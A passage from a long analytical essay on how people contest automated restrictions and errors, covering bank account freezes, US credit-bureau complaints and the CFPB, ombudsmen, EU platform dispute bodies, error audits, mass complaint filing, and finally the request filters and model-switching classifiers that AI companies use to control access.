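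An independent examiner is the best remedy when the bank can't disclose even that much. The Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets is similar, in that a court or data protection authority sees the disputed material. If a bank freezes 1,000 accounts a year and an examiner spends an hour on each, the work amounts to about half of one full-time job, which is trivial next to the thousands of people assessing alerts in Paris. Leaks are a danger, and Judge Fisher cites a case in which showing sensitive information to a few lawyers led to the disclosure of military secrets, though a bank's suspicions about a customer are usually less sensitive.

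The examiner's main weakness is that she reads only the accuser's side. Andrade's file would have shown a currency exchange with no licence to trade currency, and an examiner might well have found that suspicious. She therefore needs to question the customer, mixing in routine questions to avoid revealing which payment matters. A security-cleared lawyer often can't do this, because the order that lets the lawyer read the file may forbid discussing it with the client.

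Time limits are most useful when they apply to the secrecy as well as the restriction. A bank might have to lift the freeze after 30 days unless a named official renewed it, and to give its reasons once the investigation ended. The earlier test for provisional access favours letting Ruth draw $500 a week for rent and food in the meantime, with official permission where the law requires it. Even if three in ten customers with frozen accounts were criminals, the other seven would be honest, and an honest customer who can't pay her rent probably loses more than the $500 a criminal would gain.

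A flat daily sum is the easiest form of compensation to reconcile with secrecy, because the customer need not learn the reasons or prove her losses. If 700 of the 1,000 customers with frozen accounts turned out to be honest and each waited 30 days, $10 a day would cost the bank $210,000 a year. Where the police had asked the bank to wait, the state should pay instead. A bank is unlikely to release suspicious accounts early to save $10 a day, because fines for laundering can run into the billions.

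## Outside review and enforcement

Suppose the credit bureau tells Ruth in a second letter that it has verified her namesake's $2,300 debt as hers. She has used every step the bureau offers, and nobody there has much reason to look again. She needs someone outside the bureau who can force it to respond, such as a regulator, a court or an ombudsman. In 2025 the main US regulator of credit bureaus sharply reduced its oversight, so the bureaus' record since then gives some idea of how much outside pressure matters.

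### Three bureaus and a weakened regulator

Anyone who can't get an error corrected can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau. The credit bureau has up to 60 days to give a final answer, and it labels that answer itself. "Relief" means it changed something, usually the credit report, and "explanation" means it didn't. The CFPB doesn't rule on individual complaints, so a complaint puts pressure on the credit bureau only if the credit bureau worries about what the CFPB might do next.

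That worry eased in February 2025, when a new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the CFPB to stop nearly all of its work. The agency froze investigations and tried to fire most of its staff, although a lawsuit has so far blocked some of the cuts. *Credit Reporting*, the law firm Goodwin's review of the year, counts six credit-reporting matters that the CFPB dismissed in 2025.

In March 2026 ProPublica published an analysis of how often each bureau had reported relief:

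| Bureau | Position with the CFPB | Complaints closed with relief |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Agreed to an order on its dispute process days before the change of administration, with years of oversight | No similar fall |
| TransUnion | The CFPB approved a similar action in July 2024 but never brought it; settlement talks ended in early 2025 | Steady for several years, then roughly half the usual rate by October 2025 |
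| Experian | The CFPB sued in January 2025, and the case continues | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |

A Texan who complained about a fraudulent account got relief from Equifax but not from the other two major credit bureaus. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that the bureaus make an effort only when a lawsuit or a regulator makes them, "and now we don't have the regulator".

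### Did the retreat cause the fall?

Three firms is a very small sample. If two of them had cut relief for reasons unrelated to regulation, there would have been a one-in-three chance that the exception was the firm under an order. The order also concerned disputes that people file with Equifax directly, and did not specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. It could still have affected those complaints, since both kinds of case call for the same investigation, but this is an inference.

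TransUnion is the most useful comparison with Equifax because both were heading for similar settlements, but only Equifax had signed when the administration changed. TransUnion's relief rate did not fall until the summer, several months after its settlement talks ended.

Experian fits the theory less well. Its relief rate had the steepest fall even though it was still fighting a federal lawsuit over its handling of disputes, so a pending case evidently wasn't enough to keep the rate up. The fall may also have begun earlier. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) says Experian reported relief in nearly half of complaints in 2022, compared with ProPublica's figure of nearly 20% for 2024. The gap is large, though the two figures may not cover the same set of complaints.

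The labels companies give their responses can also mislead. In July 2022 thousands of people sent the same complaint to all three bureaus on the same day, and the CFPB compared the replies. Equifax labelled only 53 of its 8,693 complaints (under 1%) as relief, but 4,415 of its letters (about half) contained words such as "delete" or "update" that suggested a change to the report. An analyst who looked only at labels would have ranked Equifax last by a wide margin, though it may well have been first.

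Experian's figure for 2025 could be misleading in the same way. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) found that when firms chose the wrong label, it was most often "explanation" for a case where the person had received relief. Someone with access to Experian's replies could settle this by repeating the word search.

The bureaus blame mass filings by credit-repair firms, and TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel. Filings did multiply in 2025, and many baseless complaints would lower even an honest bureau's relief rate. But the CFPB's form lets people send one complaint to several companies at once, so many of them should have reached Equifax too.

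The CFPB had already tested this defence against an earlier fall in relief. The bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints in 2019 and under 2% in 2021, when they were rejecting most complaints without examining them, many because they suspected a third party was involved. Their filters flagged people who had copied the government's sample letters. In January 2022 the CFPB published a report accusing the bureaus of breaking the law, and the bureaus then relaxed the filters.

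The bureaus gave relief in 14% of the complaints that got through the strict filters and in more than 56% of those they answered individually afterwards. The CFPB counted only replies from employees who had worked in both periods. It concluded that the filters had thrown out complaints that deserved relief. If the filters had been removing mainly bogus complaints, those that got through should have succeeded more often than later complaints did.

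That is probably right, but filters alone can hardly explain such a jump, because the rejected complaints would have had to be far better than the ones the bureaus considered. The bureaus probably also became more willing to correct reports once the regulator was watching. The episode therefore supports ProPublica's reading. It also shows that relief can collapse even with the regulator intact, if it isn't paying attention.

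In June 2026 the CFPB said that the three bureaus together had closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Little of that relief can have come from Experian. At a relief rate under 1%, it would have closed fewer than 51,000 complaints with relief even if all 5.1 million complaints about the three bureaus that year had been about Experian.

The order against Equifax probably helped, though this isn't proven. Reported relief fell sharply at the two bureaus without an order while federal oversight was weakening, and mass filings alone don't explain why Equifax was different. These figures don't show which bureau was right more often. Equifax may have deleted some genuine debts to stay out of trouble, and the results of disputes filed directly with the bureaus aren't public.

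### The complaint form since February 2026

On 27 January 2026, the bureaus' trade association asked the CFPB to tighten its complaint system, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies*. Eight days later, the agency added three warning notices to its complaint form. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* says the notices appear before any financial complaint, including one about a mortgage. They tell people to dispute credit-report errors with a bureau first. JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that people must also attest that they have done so.

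In June the CFPB announced more changes. People who create online accounts must now verify both an email address and a mobile number. The agency also issued a manual to make firms use the closure labels consistently, which should make future comparisons more reliable. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) reports the National Consumer Law Center's objection that the extra steps will put off people with genuine complaints.

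Verification seems a reasonable answer to bots, and asking people to try the bureau first is fair in principle. But the CFPB is also considering letting bureaus send a complaint back if the person hadn't disputed the error first, and the bureaus' records are a poor guide to whether they had. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. If TransUnion could rely on its own records, it might return seven complaints in ten.

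Experian confirmed earlier disputes at least as often as people reported them, so it can hardly blame its low relief rate on people not filing a dispute first.

In August the CFPB stopped publishing people's descriptions of their complaints, which it had published with their consent for over a decade. The CFPB argued that these descriptions are unverified and one-sided, but that is true of any complaint, and readers can allow for it. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, describes repeatedly using these descriptions to find wider problems. A closure label can show that a bureau has stopped granting relief, but a description like Ruth's is needed to show that the bureau keeps confusing people who share a name.

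Members of Congress can also question the bureaus, though a letter alone doesn't compel an answer. After the ProPublica story, four Democratic senators wrote to the bureaus requesting data on their complaints, disputes and staffing by 14 May 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers*.

### Going to court

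Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer can sue a credit bureau that fails to investigate a dispute reasonably. If the bureau was careless, the consumer can recover actual losses. If the violation was wilful, the consumer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and the court may add punitive damages. A bureau that loses must also pay the consumer's reasonable legal fees, so a lawyer may take the case without charging in advance. The consumer can also sue a debt collector that reported the debt, but generally only after disputing the debt through a bureau, so someone who writes only to the collector could lose that claim.

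Rebecca Sheppard sued TransUnion, Equifax and Experian over her ex-husband's student loan. ProPublica reports that TransUnion settled shortly after the outlet's story about her appeared in March. Equifax and Experian denied her allegations and were still contesting the case when the senators wrote. Publicity may have helped bring about the settlement, though the timing doesn't prove it.

Lawsuits can give a firm a reason to investigate properly, if enough people bring them. Suppose that one in 1,000 people whom a bureau wrongly turns away sues, and that each suit costs the bureau $20,000, an average of $20 per wrong refusal. A ten-minute check by someone paid $20 an hour costs about $3.33, so the bureau saves money by checking if more than one in six refusals would be wrong. If only one wronged person in 10,000 sues, the average falls to $2, which is less than the cost of a check even if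 every refusal would be wrong.

These figures are invented, but the number of people who sue clearly matters. The Supreme Court's ruling in Sergio Ramirez's case reduced that number by barring people from suing in federal court if the false alerts about them had not been sent to anyone else. A settlement also tends to help only the person who signs it. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can bring broader cases, but the Commission has no power to inspect the bureaus routinely, as the CFPB could.

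### Financial ombudsmen

An ombudsman costs the customer less than a court and can still bind the firm. In the UK, a customer whose bank has wrongly closed her account first complains to the bank. The bank generally has eight weeks to reply, or 15 business days for many payment complaints. If she is unhappy with the answer, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. An investigator gives a view, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision based on what is fair and reasonable.

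If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the bank, and she can have a court enforce any money award. If she rejects it, the bank isn't bound and she can still sue. The ombudsman can also require the bank to produce documents, which matters a great deal when the bank holds most of the evidence.

Firms pay for the Service through a levy and case fees. In 2025 each firm's first few cases in a year were free, and after that the standard fee was £650 per case, even if the firm won. A bank could therefore lose more by defending a £100 charge than by refunding it. This encourages banks to settle good complaints early, but it also gives people with weak complaints some leverage. Still, the Service upholds only about a quarter of complaints.

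The main weakness is delay. Waiting eight weeks for the bank and then some months for the Service is bearable in a dispute over fees, but far too long for someone whose wages are in a frozen account.

### Dispute bodies for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act created something similar for users of online platforms. Under Article 21, they can take a dispute over a removed post or suspended account to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform generally pays the rest, and must refund the user's fee and reasonable expenses if the user wins. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

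The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that opened in late 2024, said in its first transparency report that it had overturned more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions.

The second figure includes cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user because the platform failed to supply the disputed content, so it doesn't show that platforms were wrong three times in four. Suppose a body decides 500 of 1,000 cases by default in this way, then examines the other 500 and overturns half. It has ruled for the user in 75% of all cases, but it disagreed with the platform in only 50% of those it could examine. A body should report its default rulings separately from its decisions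 on cases it examined.

It still makes sense to hold a platform's silence against it, because otherwise the platform could win every case by sending nothing. US law treats furnishers the same way when it requires a credit bureau to delete an entry that nobody has verified in time.

If a platform ignores a decision in the user's favour, the account stays closed. The user can go to court, where the decision may help as evidence but can't be enforced like a judgment. She can also complain to her national regulator. The Act requires platforms to engage with dispute bodies in good faith, and regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches. A platform that never replies is probably at risk, but one that takes part and reads the decision before declining to follow it has a much better defence. Platforms must report what share of decisions they carried out, so regulators can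 see which ones routinely refuse.

The four routes compare like this:

| Route | Time | Cost to the person | Binding on the firm? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the CFPB | Up to 60 days | Free | No | Firms reported non-monetary relief in 40% of credit-reporting complaints in 2025 |
| US lawsuit | Often a year or more unless the firm settles | A lawyer, whom the firm pays if it loses | Yes | Sheppard settled with one bureau within months; two fought on |
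| UK ombudsman | Usually eight weeks at the firm, then often months | Free | Yes, if the customer accepts | 27% upheld in late 2025 |
| EU dispute body | 90 days, or 180 if very complex | Free or a nominal fee | No | 52% overturned in early 2025 |

The routes can't be ranked by these percentages, because the cases and the definitions of success differ. The European bodies also handle very few cases, given that the platforms have hundreds of millions of users.

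### Choices for a designer

If the firm paid the outside reviewer a fee for each case it lost, the reviewer would have a reason to find against the firm. A fee that is the same whoever wins avoids this, but the European scheme lets users choose the reviewing body, so a body that sides with users more often may still attract more cases and earn more fees. Assigning cases at random among certified bodies would remove that incentive. A small deposit, refunded unless the complaint was dishonest, would discourage mass filings, though people with little money should be exempt.

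The best model for most restrictions is the British arrangement on binding decisions, under which the firm must comply if the person accepts the decision, and the person can still sue if she doesn't. Firms will object that an outsider could force them to readmit a fraudster. A designer can address this by letting a firm with specific evidence of danger ask a court for a quick review, and requiring it to comply in every other case. Advisory decisions may be enough where the firm depends on its reputation, but given Experian's figures for 2025, relying on that would be rash.

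The reviewer must also see the evidence. The CFPB passes messages between the two sides, so a credit bureau can tell it that a debt is "verified" without showing it the original application. An ombudsman can ask for the application. If a firm says it must keep the material secret, the reviewer can read it in private, as an independent examiner would in a money-laundering case. If the firm still refuses, the reviewer should assume that the missing material would have helped the person.

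The last choice is how far a ruling should apply beyond the person who complained. British rules expect firms to consider the ombudsman's decisions when they handle similar complaints. The European bodies' rulings create no such duty, so a platform can lose a case and then repeat the same mistake. Suppose an ombudsman finds that a bank's software mislabelled a Valencia money-transfer business as a currency exchange. The bank could unblock only that account, or it could search for every customer with the same label and find 400 more. The ruling should require this search and set a date by which the bank must report how many accounts it checked and how many it restored.

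## Counting hidden errors and coping with mass appeals

A bank that searches for every account with the same wrong label finds only more cases of a mistake it already knows about. To estimate how many people it has wrongly restricted in total, it must also examine restrictions nobody complained about. A sudden rise in complaints can also mislead, since a firm that gets thirty times as many as usual has probably not made thirty times as many mistakes.

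### What appeals leave out

Suppose a firm restricts 100,000 people in a year. Of these, 5,000 appeal, and the firm reverses 2,000 of the restrictions, an overturn rate of 40%. If its reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 2,000 of the appealed restrictions were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 95,000 restrictions. If all of them were right, the firm's error rate is 2%, and if all of them were wrong, it is 97%. The firm can't apply the 40% to everyone, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people who cheated.

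An audit can narrow this range without a review of every case. The firm picks 1,000 of the 95,000 unappealed cases at random, and investigators examine each one as thoroughly as they would a good appeal. If they find that 120 of these restrictions (12%) were wrong, about 11,400 of the 95,000 probably were. Adding the 2,000 errors found through appeals gives about 13,400, or 13.4% of all restrictions.

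In general, with share appealed *a*, overturn rate *o*, and share of wrong restrictions *u* in a random sample of *n* unappealed cases,

error rate = *ao* + (1 − *a*)*u*, with a 95% margin of ± 1.96(1 − *a*)√(*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*).

Here the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the error rate is probably between 11.5% and 15.3%. Auditing only 100 cases would widen the margin to about six points, and auditing 4,000 would narrow it to about one.

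The audit also showed that appeals corrected about 2,000 of 13,400 wrong restrictions, or 15%. Wrongly restricted people were roughly four times as likely to appeal as those restricted correctly, but 85% of them never appealed.

The margin covers only sampling error. If the investigators miss a fifth of the real errors and wrongly fault 5% of the sound restrictions, the same 12% means that only about 9% of the unappealed restrictions were wrong, and the total falls to 10.9%. Unsettled cases can matter even more. If the investigators find 120 errors but can't settle another 200 cases, perhaps because customers don't reply, the total could be anywhere from 13.4% to 32.4%. The firm should publish the number of unsettled cases along with its estimate.

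A bank can test its card-fraud blocks more simply by letting through a random 1% of flagged payments under $50 and counting how many the cardholders later report as fraud. The losses would be small, but the result may not hold for larger payments.

Without an audit, an overturn rate is very hard to interpret. Suppose two firms each wrongly restrict 13,400 people out of 100,000. The first makes appealing easy, gets 20,000 appeals and overturns 25% of them, which corrects 5,000 mistakes. The second hides its appeal form, gets 2,000 appeals and overturns 80%, which corrects 1,600. Judged by overturn rate, the second firm would seem fairer, even though it corrects fewer mistakes.

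### An audit of credit reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran an audit of this kind on credit reports, which FTC official Maneesha Mithal described to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. Trained staff helped 1,001 randomly selected people check 2,968 reports for errors that could affect their credit, and encouraged them to dispute any they found. Afterwards, the researchers pulled the reports again and obtained new credit scores for those that had changed.

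| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Got some change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

A better risk tier usually means cheaper loans, so about one person in 20 (about 5%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points) had an error that was probably costing them money or would have done so when they next borrowed. The FTC found that only one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

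The study counted any change after a dispute as a confirmed error. Bureaus sometimes delete correct entries and keep wrong ones, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than the results suggest.

The same data give a much lower figure when counted by report instead of by person. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a summary of several studies, cites the FTC's finding that 2.2% of reports had an error that could change the price of a loan. Both figures can be right, because each person has about three reports and an error may appear on only one of them. The share of people seems the better measure, since one bad report can be enough to spoil a loan application.

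The summary also cites a 2012 CFPB estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of people with active credit had disputed an item. Among the FTC's participants, who had a trained helper, 26% disputed one. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap is so wide that most people with something to dispute evidently never notice it or don't act on it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The state later reviewed every fraud finding from that period that nobody had appealed, so it had no need to estimate from a sample. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

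| How the agency reached the finding | Unappealed cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, or about 7% of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

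The appeals that went ahead should have alarmed the agency, because only 8% of them upheld the fraud finding. It could have audited a few hundred cases that nobody had appealed and learned within weeks that most of its findings were wrong.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not tried to cheat. They could still owe the money, but the agency should not have called them fraudsters or penalised them for fraud. In other cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. An audit should therefore record whether the facts were wrong, the accusation was wrong, or both.

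The state reversed 85% of the findings that the investigators had not handled, and still reversed 44% of those they had. The investigators seem to have helped, but the software chose which cases to refer to them, so those cases may have been stronger from the start.

The state's first, partial review had found a higher error rate, with 93% of the findings in that batch wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A firm should audit a random sample, because it can't know whether the cases that are easiest to pull are typical.

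### Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older Americans. For many expensive treatments, the insurer must approve the request before the patient gets care. In 2024 insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by the health-policy organisation KFF. Insurers reversed their decision, at least in part, in 80.7% of the appeals.

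If every appeal was decided correctly, those figures mean that between 9% and 98% of the refusals were wrong. The true share is presumably far from either end, but only an audit of unappealed refusals could estimate it.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The fall from the earlier 80.7% doesn't show that initial decisions improved, because the 2025 figure covers only six insurers and excludes urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

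In 2025 the insurer Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the first decision was wrong or the doctor's original request lacked a document. In the second case, the insurer could have asked for the document before refusing.

Outside review may also raise the overturn rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Other plans don't have this step, and their overturn rates were lower, at 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. KFF cites a government inspector's suggestion that insurers review an appeal more carefully when they know someone else will check their decision. If so, a high overturn rate partly reflects a good appeals process.

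Winning an appeal doesn't always fix the problem. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) describes a nursing-home owner who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and they won every time. An insurer that counted repeated losses over the same patient would have noticed the pattern by the third appeal.

### Who stays silent

People can't appeal a decision they never hear about, as happened in Michigan, or one they don't know is wrong, as with most people who have an error on their credit report. Others know but can't manage the process. Landau and colleagues point out that low-income people often can't afford a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity, and that appeals involve confusing paperwork and take time away from work or caring for family. Language and education also affect whether people can appeal. A patient who needs treatment this week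 may be too ill to argue, and a customer whose card fails in a shop may pay with another one.

Landau and colleagues sensibly advise agencies to monitor the number of challenges, because a high rate may reveal a flawed system. But a flawed system can also have a low rate, as in Michigan, where few findings were appealed even though most were wrong.

An audit can look specifically for these people. Suppose 10,000 of the 95,000 silent customers can't read the language of the notice. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 105 of them, too few for a useful estimate. The firm should draw a separate sample of perhaps 500 from this group, then weight the results by the group's size. If 30% of their restrictions were wrong, compared with 10% for everyone else, the firm would know to translate its notices before changing its model.

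### A thirtyfold rise in complaints

US credit bureaus have the opposite problem. In its December 2025 report, the CFPB counted almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in the 18 months to June 2025. Complaints about the three big bureaus had risen by almost 3,000% since January 2020.

The bureaus answered many of these complaints with templates of their own. The CFPB identified replies that a bureau had sent more than 1,000 times with little or no change in wording. Replies also became slower. TransUnion had long averaged about 40 days and Experian almost the full 60 that the CFPB allows, but by the last months of the study all three bureaus averaged more than 50.

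Nobody disputes that complaints have risen, but there is disagreement about why. The CFPB listed credit-repair firms, social media advice, people who complain repeatedly and people who complain about several companies at once. It added that language models and AI agents "further complicate this area". WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions more innocent explanations, such as growing awareness of the agency and tight household budgets that make people less willing to overlook a wrongful charge.

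The National Consumer Law Center (2026) blames the bureaus' errors for the rise in complaints. Applying the FTC's results to the whole population, it estimates that more than 40 million people have confirmed errors, so a small increase in the share who complain would produce an enormous spike. Millions of complaints could therefore be genuine, but the estimate does not prove that they are. By the centre's own account, later surveys found error rates similar to the FTC's, so errors can hardly have multiplied by thirty. The number of people filing complaints has changed, and so has how often they file.

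The centre also notes that companies flagged only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. But a firm that hides its involvement is hard to flag, so the real share could be much higher. The CFPB reports that companies returned 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud by the consumer, and that one bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. People often send the same complaint to all three bureaus, so a difference that large probably reflects how that bureau labels complaints more than how many are fraudulent.

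An independent team could also audit a random sample of 1,000 complaints, checking the disputed entries against the original account records to find out how many were wrong.

### Copied and machine-written complaints

The most detailed 2026 evidence of mass filing comes from Frank on Fraud, a blog for fraud investigators. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026) used an AI model, Claude Fable, to compare the 3.8 million complaint descriptions that the CFPB had published. In 2025, 59.3% of that year's descriptions matched another complaint word for word, up from 3.2% in 2015. About one description in four came from 204 templates. Sellers offered one popular template online for $5 to $15, and 30,110 complaints based on it contained the same grammatical mistake.

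The 59.3% figure probably overstates how many people copied from strangers, because one person who sends the same complaint to three bureaus also produces matching texts, unless the analysis removed such sets. But this can't explain templates that were each used more than 1,000 times, so large-scale copying does happen.

Copying doesn't prove that a complaint is false. An identity-theft victim may well buy a template because she doesn't know the law. The blog reports that 45.8% of template complaints ended in relief, compared with 20.6% of complaints in general, and concludes that people use templates because they work on the bureaus. Timing may explain part of the gap. Template complaints are concentrated in recent years, and companies reported relief in 40% of credit-reporting complaints in 2025, so a comparison within one year would be fairer.

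We can also learn very little about AI from these figures. A language model can word every letter differently, so a search for exact copies would miss them all. If people switch from templates to chatbots, the share of copies could fall while the number of baseless complaints rises.

There is little direct evidence of machine-written complaints. In March 2026 the CFPB said that language models and AI agents help bad actors "flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions", but it gave no count. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes people drafting complaints with ChatGPT and credit bureaus' software rejecting batches that share common phrases. Two strangers with the same problem may get similar letters from the same chatbot. The CFPB had already warned in January 2023 that assuming similar letters came from third parties "will increasingly be wrong".

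Suppose a chatbot writes a dispute for five cents and a ten-minute check costs a credit bureau $3.33. A million extra disputes would then cost the senders $50,000 and the bureau about $3.3 million. For the same five cents, a chatbot would also have helped an honest person in Michigan answer a fraud accusation. Chatbots can do much of what the FTC's trained helpers did, so some of the new complaints should come from wronged people who would never have complained before.

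### Ways to cope

TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes over 38 million items in 2021, so a bureau can't give every filing the same attention. Each common way to reduce the load also turns away some honest people.

| Method | What it reduces | Honest people it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Filings under false names or without the person's knowledge | People without a phone of their own; identity-theft victims whose file shows the thief's details |
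| Deposits or fees | Cheap mass filing | People who can't spare the money or don't expect to get it back |
| Grouping identical cases | Repeated reading of the same text | People who used a template to describe a real problem |
| Automatic reversal of clear errors | Needless investigations | Nobody directly, but unusual cases may get less attention |
| AI triage | Time that staff spend on hopeless cases | People who describe a good case badly or lack the usual papers |

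**Identity checks** are the CFPB's main answer. Besides its new email and phone checks, it plans to validate postal addresses. These checks should stop some filings in strangers' names, but they do little about people who use their own name and phone number to dispute debts they really owe, as most credit-repair customers presumably do.

Stricter limits would do more harm. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the bureaus' trade association also asked the CFPB to restrict the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number, but dozens of honest users can share one address at a public library or a shelter. The CFPB once accepted certain complaints only if people could give the tracking number of an earlier dispute. It dropped this rule as too strict because some people had lost the number or couldn't file the dispute. Requiring a prior dispute also makes no sense for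 some problems, such as improper use of a report, which a person often can't resolve by disputing an entry. Improper use accounted for 30% of credit-reporting complaints in 2024.

The third-party filters that the bureaus relaxed in 2022 had also shut out honest people. The CFPB's *How big three credit reporting companies are giving consumers the runaround* describes one of them, a small-business owner trying to correct a real error. Some third parties are legitimate too, such as a daughter who files for her elderly father. A bureau that suspects an unauthorised filing should ask the consumer to confirm it and start investigating once they do.

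Deposits work best against filings that are worth little to the sender. With a $10 deposit, a spammer who appeals for 10,000 fake accounts would have to tie up $100,000. But if removing a genuine debt from a credit report would save a borrower $1,000 on a car loan, and one false dispute in ten succeeds, filing is worth $100 to him and a $10 deposit won't stop him. A deposit above $100 might, but it would also stop many honest people, and exempting everyone on a low income would exempt many of the credit-repair firms' customers. Congress would also first have to change US law, which makes credit-report disputes free.

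**Grouping** cases by cause saves time. When Michigan's staff discovered that quarterly wage reports had produced false accusations, they could have searched for every case with that pattern. Grouping by wording is riskier. If 5,000 complaints share a text and a fifth are genuine, rejecting the whole batch wrongs 1,000 people. The firm can read the shared text once, but it still has to check the account and documents behind each complaint.

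**Automatic reversal** suits errors that the firm can confirm from records the complainant didn't supply, such as a collector's own file showing a different date of birth. Relying on an uploaded letter would invite forgeries. Some health insurers prevent appeals through "gold card" programmes, which KFF describes as exempting doctors from prior authorization if insurers have approved nearly all their past requests, often 90% or more. A new clinic with no track record doesn't qualify, so its patients still have to wait for authorization.

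**AI triage** probably offers the most, because an AI system can read every file before deciding which ones need a person. Suppose a bureau gets 100,000 disputes a month, of which 20,000 are well founded, and its staff can investigate 10,000. If they pick cases at random, they will reach about 2,000 of the well-founded ones. If an AI system picks 10,000 cases of which 70% are well founded, they will reach 7,000, but 13,000 well-founded disputes will remain among the 90,000 that nobody has investigated.

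The system should look for facts that someone can check, such as an account number or the name of a witness at the lender, and ask for whatever is missing. It shouldn't favour polished letters, since a chatbot can now polish any letter. A person who writes two clumsy sentences and attaches the right document should go ahead of one who sends four pages of legal citations.

At this volume the bureau can't have a person confirm every refusal, though that would be better for a lender with 400 appeals a week. It can still have a person review every case in which someone returns with new evidence, and a random 500 of the 90,000 each month. In this example, staff would find that about 14% of the 500 were well founded, give or take three percentage points. The bureau could then calculate how many more investigators it needed and check whether the AI system kept overlooking the same kinds of people.

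## Applying the lessons to AI systems that control access

A company that sells access to an AI model also has far more users than reviewers, and it has to judge users' intentions, which are harder to check than a debt. Suppose Ruth asks a model how much of her father's heart medicine would be dangerous. The company wants the model to answer her but not a poisoner, and both could type the same question.

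AI companies control access mainly by filtering individual requests, banning accounts, reserving some abilities for professionals they have vetted, and checking or estimating users' ages. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describe many of these controls in their help pages.

### Filters that refuse a request

Anthropic runs automated checks called classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers screen for offensive hacking, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model, and a few kinds of AI development. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers by default, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that replied. The user can report a mistaken block, but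 Anthropic uses these reports to improve the filters, so they work more as feedback than as an appeal.

This is less disruptive than declining a card, because Ruth still gets an answer. But she may not know what caused the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so a web page she has never seen could trigger a switch.

Anthropic also charges users when a classifier for biology, copying or AI development blocks a request before the model has begun to answer. Anthropic says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its filters and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. The sums are presumably small, but an honest user who is wrongly blocked pays for the company's mistake, which is the reverse of provisional credit. Anthropic could refund the charge for every block it later finds mistaken and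 keep most of the deterrent.

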